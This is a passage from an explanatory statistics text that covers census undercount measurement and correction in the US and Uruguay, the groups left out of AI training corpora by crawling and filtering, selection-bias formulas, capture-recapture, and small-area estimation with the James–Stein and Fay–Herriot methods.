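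For ages 18 to 29, the survey found undercounts while most versions of demographic analysis found overcounts. The two methods measured different populations, because demographic analysis includes college dormitories, where the 2020 census had serious problems, and the survey leaves them out.

The records also have gaps, mainly for migration. Depending on the assumptions, demographic analysis estimates anything from a 0.22% overcount to a 1.21% undercount for the 2020 total, a range of nearly five million people. It covers only the nation as a whole, because records of moves between states are not accurate enough. Birth and death records have identified race too inconsistently to produce estimates for most groups, so the standard estimates separate only Black and non-Black people. The Bureau made experimental estimates for Hispanic people under 30, but the National Academies judge their range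 too wide to be useful. The evidence for the large increase in the Hispanic undercount therefore comes only from the survey.

Neither method works well for small places. The Bureau published survey-based estimates for large counties in 2010, but it published none below the state level for 2020 because it judged the modeling error too great. Estimates made without a model would be limited by sample size. A county with 1% of the survey's sample would have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, about ten times the national one, so only a census error of more than about four points would be distinguishable from chance. Few counties have even 1% of the population. County estimates therefore have to use information from other places, as small-area estimation does.

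### The dispute over the 1990 count

If a survey shows which groups the census missed, the government could use it to correct the count. It nearly did so after the 1990 census. The Census Bureau first estimated from that year's survey that the net undercount was 2.1%, or about 5.3 million people, and later revised this to 1.6%. The revised undercount was 0.7% for non-Hispanic White people, 4.6% for Black people, 5.0% for Hispanic people and 12.2% for American Indians on reservations.

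The planned correction divided the population into more than a thousand groups by characteristics such as age, sex, race, region and home ownership. Statisticians would estimate a correction factor for each group and multiply the group's count in every block in the country by that factor. If a group's factor was 1.05 and the census counted 40 of its members in a block, the corrected count would be 42.

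Barbara Bryant, the Bureau's director, favored the correction, as did seven of the nine members of the Bureau's internal committee on the undercount. Supporters argued that the errors were systematic, running in the same direction as in earlier censuses and depriving the same communities of money and political representation each time. They also argued that publishing the raw count was no more neutral than correcting it, because it amounted to estimating every group's undercount as zero, which was certainly false.

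In July 1991 Robert Mosbacher, the Secretary of Commerce, overruled the Census Bureau officials who had recommended correcting the 1990 count. Based on the figures available then, the correction would have moved two seats in the House of Representatives from Wisconsin and Pennsylvania to California and Arizona.

Several statisticians, including David Freedman, Kenneth Wachter and Leo Breiman, thought Mosbacher was right. They first criticized the data. After the decision, the Bureau found that a computer error had added about a million people to the estimated undercount, and Breiman argued that mistakes in matching and other processing accounted for most of the rest.

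The critics also pointed to people whom both the census and the survey had missed. Demographic analysis put the 1990 undercount of Black men at about 8.5%, while the survey put it at 4.9%. Missing the same people in both counts causes correlation bias, which makes an undercount look too small, whereas matching errors usually make it look too large. The critics said the two errors might roughly cancel in the national total, but nobody had shown that they cancel in each state, and the allocation of House seats depends on how the population is distributed between states.

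They also objected to the assumption that one factor suits a group everywhere. If two towns each have 1,000 residents, all from the same group, and the census counts 900 in one and 1,000 in the other, the factor is 2,000 / 1,900, or about 1.053.

| | True population | Census | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 1,000 | 900 | 947 |
| Second town | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,053 |
| Both | 2,000 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

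The correction fixes the combined total but makes a correct count wrong. Whether the towns' figures improve overall depends on the measure. The sum of the absolute errors rises slightly, from 100 to about 105, while the sum of their squares falls by almost half. The first town's share of the combined population doesn't change, because both counts grow by the same percentage. Such a correction can move money or seats between places with different mixes of groups, but it can't help a place that the census counted unusually badly.

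Later evidence supported the critics' doubts about the size of the correction more than their doubts about its direction. The Bureau's next survey, in 2000, at first indicated a net undercount of 3.3 million people. After a more thorough search for duplicates, the Bureau revised this to a net overcount of 1.3 million. A correction based on the first estimate would have added people to a total that was already too high. The revised results still showed that the census had undercounted Black and Hispanic people and overcounted White people, as it did again in 2010 and 2020. The case for correction was therefore strongest for large groups and weakest for the total and for small places.

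New York City and other governments sued, and in *Wisconsin v. City of New York* (1996) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld Mosbacher's decision. The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress wide discretion over the census and that Congress had delegated this discretion to the Secretary. It held that a Secretary could reasonably put accurate population shares ahead of an accurate total and find the evidence for the correction too weak. The Court did not find that the raw count was more accurate.

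In 1999 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Census Act forbids using sampling to calculate the population figures for dividing House seats among the states. The survey results for 2020 therefore serve to evaluate the census, and the official counts still contain the errors.

### Weighting a census in Uruguay

Uruguay's statistics office corrected its 2023 census. Its post-enumeration survey indicated that the count had missed 10.3% of the population, up from 4.07% in 2011. In Montevideo, the capital, the count missed about 18% of people in the poorest areas and 3% in the richest. Nationally, it missed 14% to 15% of people aged 25 to 35, and the rural undercount rate was about twice the national average.

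The office first used government records to find people who showed "signs of life", meaning recent dealings with a public agency, but were not in the count. It added about 350,000 of them, bringing the total to 3,444,451. This corrected the headcount, but the records gave only sex, age and rough location, not education, housing or who lived with whom. The office also tried filling in missing households by copying the answers of similar ones that the census had reached. This barely changed the results, because the copied answers came from the same unrepresentative households.

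*Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (Ferreira and Goyeneche, 2026) describes how the office then treated the households the census had reached as a very large sample with unknown chances of selection, and estimated those chances.

Some households had answered online, but an enumerator still had to visit each one to confirm the address. The office therefore knew that these households existed, whether or not an enumerator linked them to a dwelling. In each of about 4,500 small areas, it used the fraction of these households that enumerators had linked to estimate the chance that they reached any household. If they linked 80% of the online households in an area, every counted household there received a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. The office capped these weights at 2.5 to keep a few households from dominating the results.

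It then calibrated the weights, adjusting them so that the weighted totals matched the combined headcount by sex, single year of age and department (Uruguay's equivalent of a province). Everyone in a household kept the same weight, so statistics about people remained consistent with statistics about households.

Together the two steps form a doubly robust estimator. Its general form is

estimated total = sum over everyone of predicted value + sum over counted people of (actual value − predicted value) / chance of being counted

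Only one of the two models needs to be correct. If the predictions are right on average, the differences in the second sum average out to zero, even if the chances are wrong. If the chances are right, the second sum corrects any errors in the predictions. In Uruguay the predictions were based on age, sex and department, so they required only population totals, not a record of each missing person's circumstances.

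Weighting raised every measure of deprivation that Ferreira and Goyeneche report. The share of people in dwellings made of inadequate materials rose from 17.3% to 18.1%, and the share with more than two people per room from 13.5% to 14.3%. The share living in informal settlements rose from 4.5% to 5.5%. Most of these changes are small for a census that missed a tenth of the country, and a formula in the paper explains why:

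bias = fraction missed × (average among people counted − average among people missed)

The estimated rate of inadequate materials among the missed people is 24.3%, so the bias is 0.103 × (17.3 − 24.3), or about −0.7 percentage points. Even a large difference between counted and missed people shifts the national average only a little, but it matters a good deal for planning services in poor districts.

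The evidence for the weights is encouraging but incomplete. The estimated chances agreed well with the post-enumeration survey for the country and for broad groups, and the areas with high estimated omission were mostly poor (the correlation with poverty in Montevideo was 0.67). But the 24.3% is a result of the weighting, since nobody interviewed the missing 350,000 about their homes. The method also assumes that, after accounting for age and sex, missed households resemble the counted ones in the same small area. If the missed families were the worst housed in each area, the corrected figures are still too low.

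The government records were also unreliable for small places. They tended to assign people to the larger towns, and in scattered rural areas they gave an estimated census undercount of less than 4%, compared with about 20% from the survey. The office therefore did not use the combined headcount for areas smaller than a department. It corrected the populations of towns and villages separately, partly using the number of household electricity meters.

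### A census without race questions

All the estimates by race above depend on people reporting their race in both the census and the survey. In September 2026, the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed to stop asking about race in the 2030 census. The Bureau argues that the count "should be colorblind". It also expects a shorter form to encourage more people to respond, according to *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026). The Bureau could still take race data from government records and ask about race in other surveys.

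Dual-system estimation needs the group's size in the census, its size in the survey, and the number of matches. If the census didn't record group membership, the first number would be missing. In the example with 200 hard-to-count people, a survey that asked about membership would still find 100 of them and match 50 to the census, which is enough to show that the census reached about half. But nobody would know how many of the 860 census records belonged to the group, so nobody could estimate its true size. The Bureau also couldn't tell which groups the duplicates came from, so it couldn't calculate a group's net undercount or overcount. In demographic analysis, it would lose the comparison for Black people but could still check the count by age and sex.

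The Bureau might take race from other government files and add it to census records, as it already does in some of its work. Contreras reports that the proposal does not say whether the Bureau would do this in 2030. A file may list a different race from the one a person reports. Suppose 100,000 people describe themselves as members of a group, the census counts all of them, and the files list 5,000 of them under another group. The comparison would then show a 5% undercount, about the same as the Hispanic undercount in 2020, even though the census missed nobody.

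How a census collects data on race affects the results. The share of Americans recorded as having two or more races rose from 2.9% in 2010 to 10.2% in 2020, and the Census Bureau attributes a substantial part of this increase to changes in the question and in how it coded the answers.

The American Community Survey would still ask about race, but it reaches only a sample of households, and the Bureau weights its results to population totals that build on the previous census. The Population Association of America and Association of Population Centers (2026), which represent demographers and other researchers, object that governments would have no comparable source of complete data across states and localities. They doubt that the questions are much of a burden, since the census form is already very short. If dropping the questions led more people to respond, the count could improve for some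 groups, but the Bureau would have difficulty identifying those groups.

The proposal would also change who the census is meant to count. It would exclude noncitizens without green cards from the figures used to divide House seats, and assign each person to the place where they "lawfully" spent the most days between January 3 and April 1, using tax records as evidence. People it excludes would no longer count as omissions, so a lower measured undercount in 2030 would not necessarily mean a better census.

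In The Census Project's *Proposed & Untested Changes to 2030 Census Residence Rule Risk the Accuracy* (2026), six former directors and acting directors of the Census Bureau oppose all the proposed changes. They note that tax records leave out many people, especially children, and that the address on a return may be a post-office box or a tax preparer's office. In a simulation for 2020, returns covering 5.2 million people would have arrived too late for the state totals. Children are already among the people the census misses most, so relying on tax records could worsen their undercount.

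The Bureau accepted comments until November 2, 2026, and had not issued a final rule by early December. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) counts nearly 150,000 comments, most of them opposed, although commenters are not a random sample of the public. According to the campaign group Hands Off Our Census (2026), the Bureau must send Congress the topics for the 2030 census by April 1, 2027, and the exact questions a year later.

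## Finding who is missing from a training dataset

Unlike a census, which is supposed to count everyone, a training dataset has no target count. Developers usually collect web text because there is a lot of it, without intending it to count or represent anyone.

Measuring an undercount in a census requires a defined target population, a unit to count, and a second, independent listing. A corpus (a large collection of text) usually has none of these.

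The target population for a census is everyone living in the country on a certain day. For an English corpus, it might be all English speakers, the people who will use the model, or everything ever written in English. A dialect that many people speak but few write would have a large shortfall if the target is all English speakers, and perhaps none if it is everything ever written in English.

The unit in a corpus is usually a document, such as the text from one web address, rather than a person as in a census. One person may have written thousands of documents or none. Most documents have no record of who wrote them or where. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) notes that developers organize most large web corpora by detected language, not by region, so users have to infer where a text came from using clues such as the web address. *AtlasNLP* (2026), an inventory of datasets in 1,245 languages, warns that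 a language label doesn't establish which country a dataset represents. French text, for example, could come from Senegal, Canada or France.

Server location is another, weaker clue to who is missing. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a set of 365 million English documents from one month of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. C4 had only 3.4% as many pages hosted in India as in the United States, and 0.03% as many hosted in Nigeria, though India and Nigeria each have tens of millions of English speakers. But Nigerians can publish on American servers, so these figures can't show how many Nigerian writers are missing.

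### Where people drop out

Some people never write online. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), an active minority of users produces most web content, and people from rich Western countries are overrepresented in that minority. Other people write online, but crawlers, which are programs that collect pages by following links, tend to miss pages that few sites link to or that require a login. Audits of filters don't measure how much text is missing from either group, because they start from text already collected.

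After crawling the web, developers keep only text in the languages they want. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), an English filter kept 28.2% of a large pool of web text. Most of the discarded text was presumably in other languages, but such filters also remove some English.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tests whose English web pages common data filters remove. It uses 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where the owners describe themselves. The researchers used these descriptions to work out where the owners lived and what they did, then ran ten filters on another page from each site. One language filter, set to remove the lowest-scoring pages, removed pages from East Asian sites 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern European sites. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but contained foreign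 names that lowered their English scores. All the pages had already passed a looser English filter, so the full loss is probably larger.

Developers also try to remove low-quality text, often by training a classifier to recognize text that resembles a trusted source, such as Wikipedia. Lucy and colleagues describe an earlier study of high-school newspapers, in which GPT-3's quality filter gave higher scores to text from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas.

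Lucy and colleagues found that most quality filters kept individuals' pages more often than organizations' pages, and that a country's scores had no significant relationship with its economic output. Both findings contradict the expectation that these filters would remove amateurs and people in poor countries most often.

The topic of a page usually mattered more. One filter used pages that Reddit users had linked to as its model of good text. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages removed 31% of those by home inspectors, while 43% of game developers' pages scored in the top tenth. In general, people in less prestigious occupations lost slightly more pages. A quality filter can therefore remove a group because its members write about topics the filter scores low, even if it doesn't respond to their dialect or country.

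### Blocklists and dialects

C4's developers also discarded every document that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. Dodge and colleagues used a classifier to guess the dialect of each document in C4 and in a version made without this blocklist. The blocklist had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, compared with 6.2% of those in English associated with White Americans. Only 31% of the removed documents belonged to clusters that were mostly about sex. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

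In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) applied the same classifier to 12 public corpora. The blocklist lowered the share of African American English in C4 from 0.11% of documents to 0.07%. The dialect was already very rare before the blocklist, so most of any shortfall must have another cause. Among the other corpora, the share ranged from 0.18% in one with little filtering to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only text that seems educational.

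Black people make up about 12% of US adults, but dividing 0.07% by 12% would not give a coverage rate, because many Black Americans don't use the dialect and those who do may not use it on a web page.

The classifier is also unreliable. Three native speakers of the dialect checked about a thousand C4 texts that it had picked out. They found recognizable features of the dialect in 45% of the texts it scored at 50–60% probability, but in only 23% of those it scored above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and names of rappers. The classifier may also have missed real examples, so the true share could be higher or lower than 0.07%. The 42% removal rate is uncertain for the same reason. Still, a separate tool that detects grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home", found every feature less often after blocklist filtering. Most of the 16 filters that Deas and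 colleagues tested also kept mainstream English more often than African American English.

Newer audits look at which groups a text mentions. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters those reports described. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also made groups that are vulnerable to discrimination less visible in the data.

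*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) ran four filters on sentences from about 100,000 English web documents. C4's blocklist flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, the blocklist flagged 99.3% and a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities flagged 0.4%.

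These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. Suppose 1,000 sentences mention a group, the filters flag ten of them, and the blocklist flags nine of those ten. The audit's measure would be 90%, although the blocklist flags only 0.9% of all the sentences that mention the group. The audit is therefore better evidence that filters disagree about groups than of how much text about each group they remove.

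Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so this figure doesn't apply to flagged text in general.

Developers could filter less, but they disagree about how much this would hurt a model's performance. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that low-quality text did surprisingly little harm to training. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), however, German-language models learned more from several passes over a small, strictly filtered dataset than from one pass over a larger, less filtered one. A filter could also improve a model's average performance while making the model worse for the people whose text the filter removes.

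### How much a selective dataset is worth

The formula that Bradley and colleagues used to explain the errors in vaccine surveys comes from Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. With f for the fraction of the population that a dataset includes, it becomes

error of the sample mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

As before, ρ is the correlation between outcome and inclusion, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The formula follows from a few lines of algebra:

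1. Let R be 1 for each person in the dataset and 0 for everyone else, and let Y be the person's outcome. The sample mean is the population average of R × Y, divided by f.
2. Subtracting the population average of Y gives an error of (average of R × Y − f × average of Y) / f. The part in parentheses is the covariance of R and Y.
3. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so the error is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ / f, which simplifies to the formula.

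The formula is exact however the data were collected, as long as the recorded outcomes are correct.

Suppose half the people in a population of one million hold some opinion. A dataset includes 52.5% of the people who hold it and 47.5% of those who don't, or 500,000 people in all. In the dataset, 52.5% hold the opinion, so the error is 2.5 percentage points. Here f is 0.5, the square root is 1, σ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.05, so the formula gives the same error: 0.05 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.025.

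A random sample of m people has an expected squared error of about σ²/m. Setting this equal to the squared error of the selective dataset gives

m ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

In the example, m is 1 / 0.0025, or 400. The 500,000 records are only as informative as a random sample of 400 people, but someone who treated them as a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.14 points. The formula for m doesn't include the size of the population, so 115 million records out of 230 million people would also be equivalent to a random sample of 400 if ρ were the same. If the dataset covered 80% of the population with the same ρ, it would be equivalent to a random sample of 1,600.

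A much smaller correlation can also greatly reduce a sample's accuracy when f is small. Meng estimates that ρ was about −0.005 for reported support for Donald Trump in a large survey before the 2016 US election. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would also be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

The vaccine surveys of 2021 are a real example. Bradley and colleagues examined the Facebook survey, the much more accurate small panel, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, which had about 75,000 respondents a wave and overestimated first-dose uptake by 14 percentage points.

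Selective recruitment explains part of this. People with at most a high-school education made up 39% of US adults but 21% of the Facebook survey, even after weighting, because its weights didn't include education. Household Pulse did weight by education and race, and still overestimated vaccination. The Bureau invited only households for which it had a phone number or email address, about 81% of those on its list. The small panel recruited by post and gave tablets to people without internet access.

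Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the panel using only age and gender, to roughly match the Facebook survey's weights. The reweighted panel overestimated vaccination by 2 percentage points, while the Facebook survey overestimated it by 11. The difference in accuracy apparently came more from how the surveys found people than from how they weighted them.

Reinhart and Tibshirani, who designed the Facebook survey, object in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that a dataset can be bad for one task and good for another. They built the survey to track changes and compare places. If it overestimated vaccination by the same amount in every state, it would still rank the states correctly. They calculate that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well as the survey did in late March 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer. They also note that ρ, as Bradley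 and colleagues calculate it, includes errors from people answering incorrectly.

The objection matters for training data because they serve many purposes at once. A model may still learn grammar from a corpus that badly misrepresents what people think. But we can take Y to be a fixed model's loss on each person's text. The formula then gives the gap between the average loss in the dataset and the average over everyone. If the dataset mostly includes people whose text the model predicts well, the dataset's average will be too low, and collecting more data in the same way will do little to fix this. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about machine learning on passively collected data.

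Nobody can calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because R is 1 for everyone in it. Bradley and colleagues could compare their data with official vaccination counts, and Meng could use election results, but comparable figures rarely exist for a web corpus.

### Could a second list reveal the missing people?

Dual-system estimation calculates a population's size by multiplying the sizes of two lists and dividing by the number of matches. A developer could use it to estimate how many people two crawls both missed. However, crawlers that follow the same links tend to find the same people, which raises the number of matches and makes the estimate too low.

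Suppose 1,000 people write online in some dialect. Many sites link to the pages of 600 of them, and each of two crawlers finds 90% of these people. Few sites link to the other 400, and each crawler finds 10% of them. On average, each crawler finds 580 people and 490 appear in both lists, so the estimate is 580 × 580 / 490, or about 687. This implies that both crawlers missed about 17 people, when they missed 330.

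If the developer knew which group each person belonged to, they could correct this by estimating the two groups separately. But if the crawlers had no chance of finding the 400, neither list would contain any of them, and no calculation from the two lists could reveal them.

Dodge and colleagues report a real overlap of this kind. The Internet Archive, which also crawls the web, had indexed about 65% of the addresses in C4. Pages that one crawler finds are easier for another to find, so 65% is not a reliable estimate of the Archive's coverage of the whole web. The figure also measures web addresses, not people.

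With three lists, statisticians can allow any two of them to depend on each other. Suppose the third list in the example comes from a survey that reaches half of the 1,000 people, regardless of links.

| Lists that include the person | Number of people |
|---|---|
| First crawl only | 45 |
| Second crawl only | 45 |
| Survey only | 165 |
| Both crawls, not the survey | 245 |
| First crawl and survey | 45 |
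| Second crawl and survey | 45 |
| All three | 245 |

The estimated number missing from all three is the product of the three "only" numbers and the "all three" number, divided by the product of the three numbers for exactly two lists:

(45 × 45 × 165 × 245) / (245 × 45 × 45) = 165

Adding these 165 to the 835 people on at least one list gives the correct total of 1,000. The formula assumes that the dependence between any two lists is equally strong among people on the third list and people not on it. Researchers can't test this assumption from the lists alone.

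*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) makes this assumption more plausible by applying it separately to people with the same recorded characteristics, such as age and sex, much as the Census Bureau makes separate estimates for different groups. Some records lack these characteristics, so the method also assumes that, given what is recorded, the missing values don't affect which records are incomplete.

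One study used three lists to estimate that 59,441 people died in Gaza from October 2023 to June 2024 (95% confidence interval 50,708 to 68,173), about 26% more than the official figure. Web documents seldom record the author's age or sex, and a dialect classifier that is wrong more than half the time would be a poor substitute for that information.

Lists can also include people who aren't in the population. Sweden's population register still contains many immigrants who have left the country without telling the authorities. *A capture-recapture hidden Markov model framework for register-based inference of population size* (Brown, Matechou and colleagues, 2026) uses people's records over several years to estimate who is still present. The method also allows for unrecorded differences in how likely people are to appear in each register.

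Text in a corpus may also not come from the people it seems to represent. Deas and colleagues found company accounts posting text that resembled African American English. C4's largest source is a patent site, and more than a tenth of its patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so software may have translated them into English.

A survey of people would provide a more useful second list than links do. Suppose a developer asks 200 randomly chosen speakers of a dialect where they have written online. Eighty have never written online, the crawl missed everything written by another 60, and filters removed everything written by 36 more. The corpus then contains text by 24 of the 200, or 12%, and the developer knows why the others are missing. The 12% would be too high if people who avoid the survey also tend to stay off the web. Ferreira and Goyeneche describe a similar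 problem in Uruguay, where the census missed poor people most often and government records were also more likely to leave them out.

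## How small-area estimation borrows strength across groups

A survey can give everyone in a country the same chance of selection and still reach only 20 people in a particular county. Suppose the county's poverty rate is 20% and the national rate is 13%. A direct estimate, which uses only the county's own data, is right on average, but with 20 people it typically misses by about 9 percentage points. The national rate misses by 7 points, so it is the better guess, even though it makes no separate use of the county's responses.

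The midpoint between the national rate and the direct estimate is typically off by about 5.7 points, less than either one. It has half the bias of the national rate and half the scatter of the direct estimate.

The best mixture depends on how unusual the county is, which can't be judged from 20 respondents. But a survey that covers hundreds of counties shows how much counties usually differ, and small-area estimation uses that variation to set the weight given to each county's own data. The "area" can be any group with few sampled members, such as a school district or an age group within a state. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because each estimate lies between the group's own data and a prediction based on all the groups.

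### Stein's result

In 1955 Charles Stein proved that if you estimate three or more means and judge the estimates by their total squared error, you can always do better than estimating each mean from its own data. Many statisticians found this hard to believe.

Stein and Willard James published a simple formula for this in 1961. Suppose there are k groups, and every direct estimate has normally distributed sampling error with a variance of 1. (If the variances are equal but not 1, a change of units makes them 1.) Pick a guess, m, before seeing the data, and let S be the sum of the squared distances between the direct estimates and m. Then

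new estimate = m + (1 − (k − 2)/S) × (direct estimate − m)

With ten groups and S = 16, the factor in front of the last bracket is 1 − 8/16 = 1/2, so every estimate moves halfway to the guess.

S indicates how much of the spread is noise. If all ten true values were equal to m, sampling error alone would make S about 10 on average. Real differences between the true values and m add to that. When S is small, the direct estimates probably differ mostly by chance, and the formula shrinks them a lot. When S is large, it hardly moves them. (If S is below k − 2, the factor becomes negative, and the usual fix is to set it to zero and use the guess for every group.)

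The direct estimates for ten groups have an expected total squared error of 10. With the James–Stein formula, the expected total is 2 if the guess is right for every group. It is at most 6.4 if the true values are all one standard error from the guess, and at most 9.94 if they are all ten standard errors from it.

The theorem holds even for unrelated quantities, such as a town's rainfall, a school's test scores and the weight of a whale. But without a good guess for each quantity, the improvement is far too small to matter, as the last figure shows. Large gains require groups that resemble each other, or other information that predicts their values.

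Some statisticians doubted that the gains would be large. John Tukey said in 1972 that they would not exceed 10% in practice. Efron and Morris (1975) responded with an example from baseball in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*. They took 18 players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and predicted their batting averages (the fraction of official at-bats that produce a hit) for the rest of it. In the formula, they replaced the guess made in advance with the average of the 18 players, which requires at least four groups and changes k − 2 to k − 3. The formula kept only about a fifth of each player's distance from that average.

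| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Santo | .244 | .259 | .269 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

Shrinking the direct estimates reduced their total squared error by 71%, from 17.56 to 5.01, on a scale that gives all the players about the same sampling variance.

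The guarantee covers only the total error across all groups. Shrinkage made the estimates worse for three of the 18 players, including Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was an unusually good hitter. His direct estimate was .054 too high and his shrunken estimate .056 too low. With k groups, the expected squared error for one group can rise to about k/4 times that of its direct estimate, so the groups that differ most from the others may get worse estimates even as the total error falls.

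Anyone who followed baseball could have predicted Clemente's season better than the formula did, because he had hit well for years and the formula used only the first 45 at-bats.

### When some groups have more data than others

The basic formula also requires the same sampling variance for every group, which is why Efron and Morris needed players with exactly 45 at-bats. Real groups differ in size. Their second example was a study that tested the blood of 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection. For each city, they compared the number of infections with the number expected from the ages of the people tested.

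The city with the highest rate was 29% above expectation, but the standard error was 30 points. The next city was 21% above expectation, with a standard error of only 4 points. A version of the method for unequal variances kept about 12% of the first city's excess and 90% of the second's, so the estimates became 3.5% and 19% above expectation. The first city's high rate was probably mostly noise, and the city fell from first place to twelfth.

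### The Fay–Herriot model

In 1979 Robert Fay and Roger Herriot of the U.S. Census Bureau published a model that handles both unequal samples and outside knowledge. It has three lines, which apply to every group:

- direct estimate = true value + sampling error
- true value = prediction + group effect
- prediction = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The sampling error in the first line has mean zero and variance d, which the model treats as known. This variance differs between groups and is usually smaller for groups with more data.

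The last line is a regression on auxiliary information, meaning data known for every group that help predict the quantity of interest. For poverty, x₁ could be the fraction of a county's residents who receive food assistance. The coefficients β are the same for all groups, so a county with no respondents still gets a prediction.

The group effect in the second line is the difference between a group's true value and the regression's prediction. The model treats group effects as random draws with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². If σ² is small, groups with the same auxiliary information have nearly the same true value.

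Now combine the two sources by giving the direct estimate a weight of w and the prediction a weight of 1 − w. The direct estimate differs from the truth by the sampling error, and the prediction differs from it by minus the group effect. The combined error is therefore

w × sampling error − (1 − w) × group effect

If the two are unrelated, the expected squared error is

w² × d + (1 − w)² × σ²

This is lowest where w × d = (1 − w) × σ². Solving for w gives the best weight, which statisticians usually write as γ:

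γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

estimate = γ × direct estimate + (1 − γ) × prediction

With this value of γ, the expected squared error is γ × d, which is always less than both d, the error of the direct estimate, and σ², the error of the prediction. This is an average over groups that follow the model, so the estimate for any one group may not improve.

The two options from the start of this section are the extremes. If σ² is zero, γ is zero and every group gets the prediction, or the common average if there is no auxiliary information. If σ² is very large, γ is close to 1 and every group keeps its direct estimate.

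### A worked example

Suppose 12 of 20 people in a group pass a test, and the regression predicts a pass rate of 0.80. The direct estimate is 0.60, and its sampling variance is 0.6 × 0.4 / 20 = 0.012. Let σ² be 0.004, so true pass rates typically differ from their predictions by about 6 points. Then

γ = 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.012) = 0.25

estimate = 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.75

The expected squared error is 0.25 × 0.012 = 0.003, so the typical error is 5.5 points, compared with 11 points for the direct estimate alone.

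If the group keeps passing at the same 60% rate as the sample grows, the estimate moves toward 0.60.

| People sampled | γ | Estimate | Typical error of the direct estimate | Typical error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.785 | 0.219 | 0.061 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.110 | 0.055 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.700 | 0.063 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.675 | 0.049 | 0.039 |
| 500 | 0.89 | 0.621 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
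| 2,000 | 0.97 | 0.606 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

In this example, γ equals n / (n + 60), where n is the number of people sampled. The prediction therefore has the same weight as 60 more people from the group, 80% of whom passed. Adding those 48 imaginary passes to the 12 real ones gives 60 out of 80, or 0.75 again. If the sample had 2,000 people, adding the 60 imaginary ones would hardly change the estimate.

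### Where the numbers come from

Statisticians estimate σ² from all the groups together. The squared distance between a direct estimate and its prediction should average σ² + d. If this average is 0.016 across many groups, and sampling error accounts for 0.012 of it, then σ² is about 0.004. This calculation is unreliable with only a handful of groups. The result can also be negative, in which case statisticians set σ² to zero, which gives no weight to any group's own data.

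The sampling variance d is also uncertain, although the model treats it as known. If all 20 people had passed, the usual formula would give d = 1 × 0 / 20 = 0 and therefore γ = 1, so the estimate would rely entirely on a sample of 20. Statisticians often avoid this by predicting d from sample size instead of calculating it separately for each group.

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, which applies the model to AI benchmarks, points out that the assumptions matter most in the smallest groups. A direct estimate from a few people may not be close to normally distributed, and a bad regression does the most damage in these groups because their estimates rely on it most. In large groups, d approaches zero, so the estimate approaches the direct one even if the regression is bad.

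This return to the direct estimate is reassuring only if the direct estimate is unbiased. The earlier evaluator collected 2,000 answers from a group's fluent writers and measured an accuracy of 80% when the truth was 60%. The formula gives d = 0.00008, so with the same σ² of 0.004, γ is 0.98, and the combined estimate would keep almost all of the 20-point error. Small-area estimation reduces sampling error but doesn't correct coverage error that the evaluator hasn't noticed.

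### Income in small places

Fay and Herriot developed their model for a practical problem. In the 1970s the federal government shared some of its revenue with states and local governments, and Congress told the Census Bureau to estimate the population and income per person of each one. Many were villages with a few hundred residents. Fay recalls in *The Area-Level Model* (2024) that the income figures came from questions the 1970 census asked only 20% of the population.

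The relative standard error of these income figures was roughly 3/√N, where N is the place's estimated population, or 13% for 500 people and 30% for 100. The Bureau had therefore replaced the local figure with the county average for places with fewer than 500 residents, while places just above that cutoff kept their own figure.

The model replaced this sudden switch with a gradual one. The regression used the county's income and, for most places, local housing values and the income residents reported on their tax returns. Fay and Herriot worked with logarithms, so d was about 9/N. If σ² were 0.03, for example, the local figure would get a weight of 25% in a village of 100 people and 63% in a town of 500.

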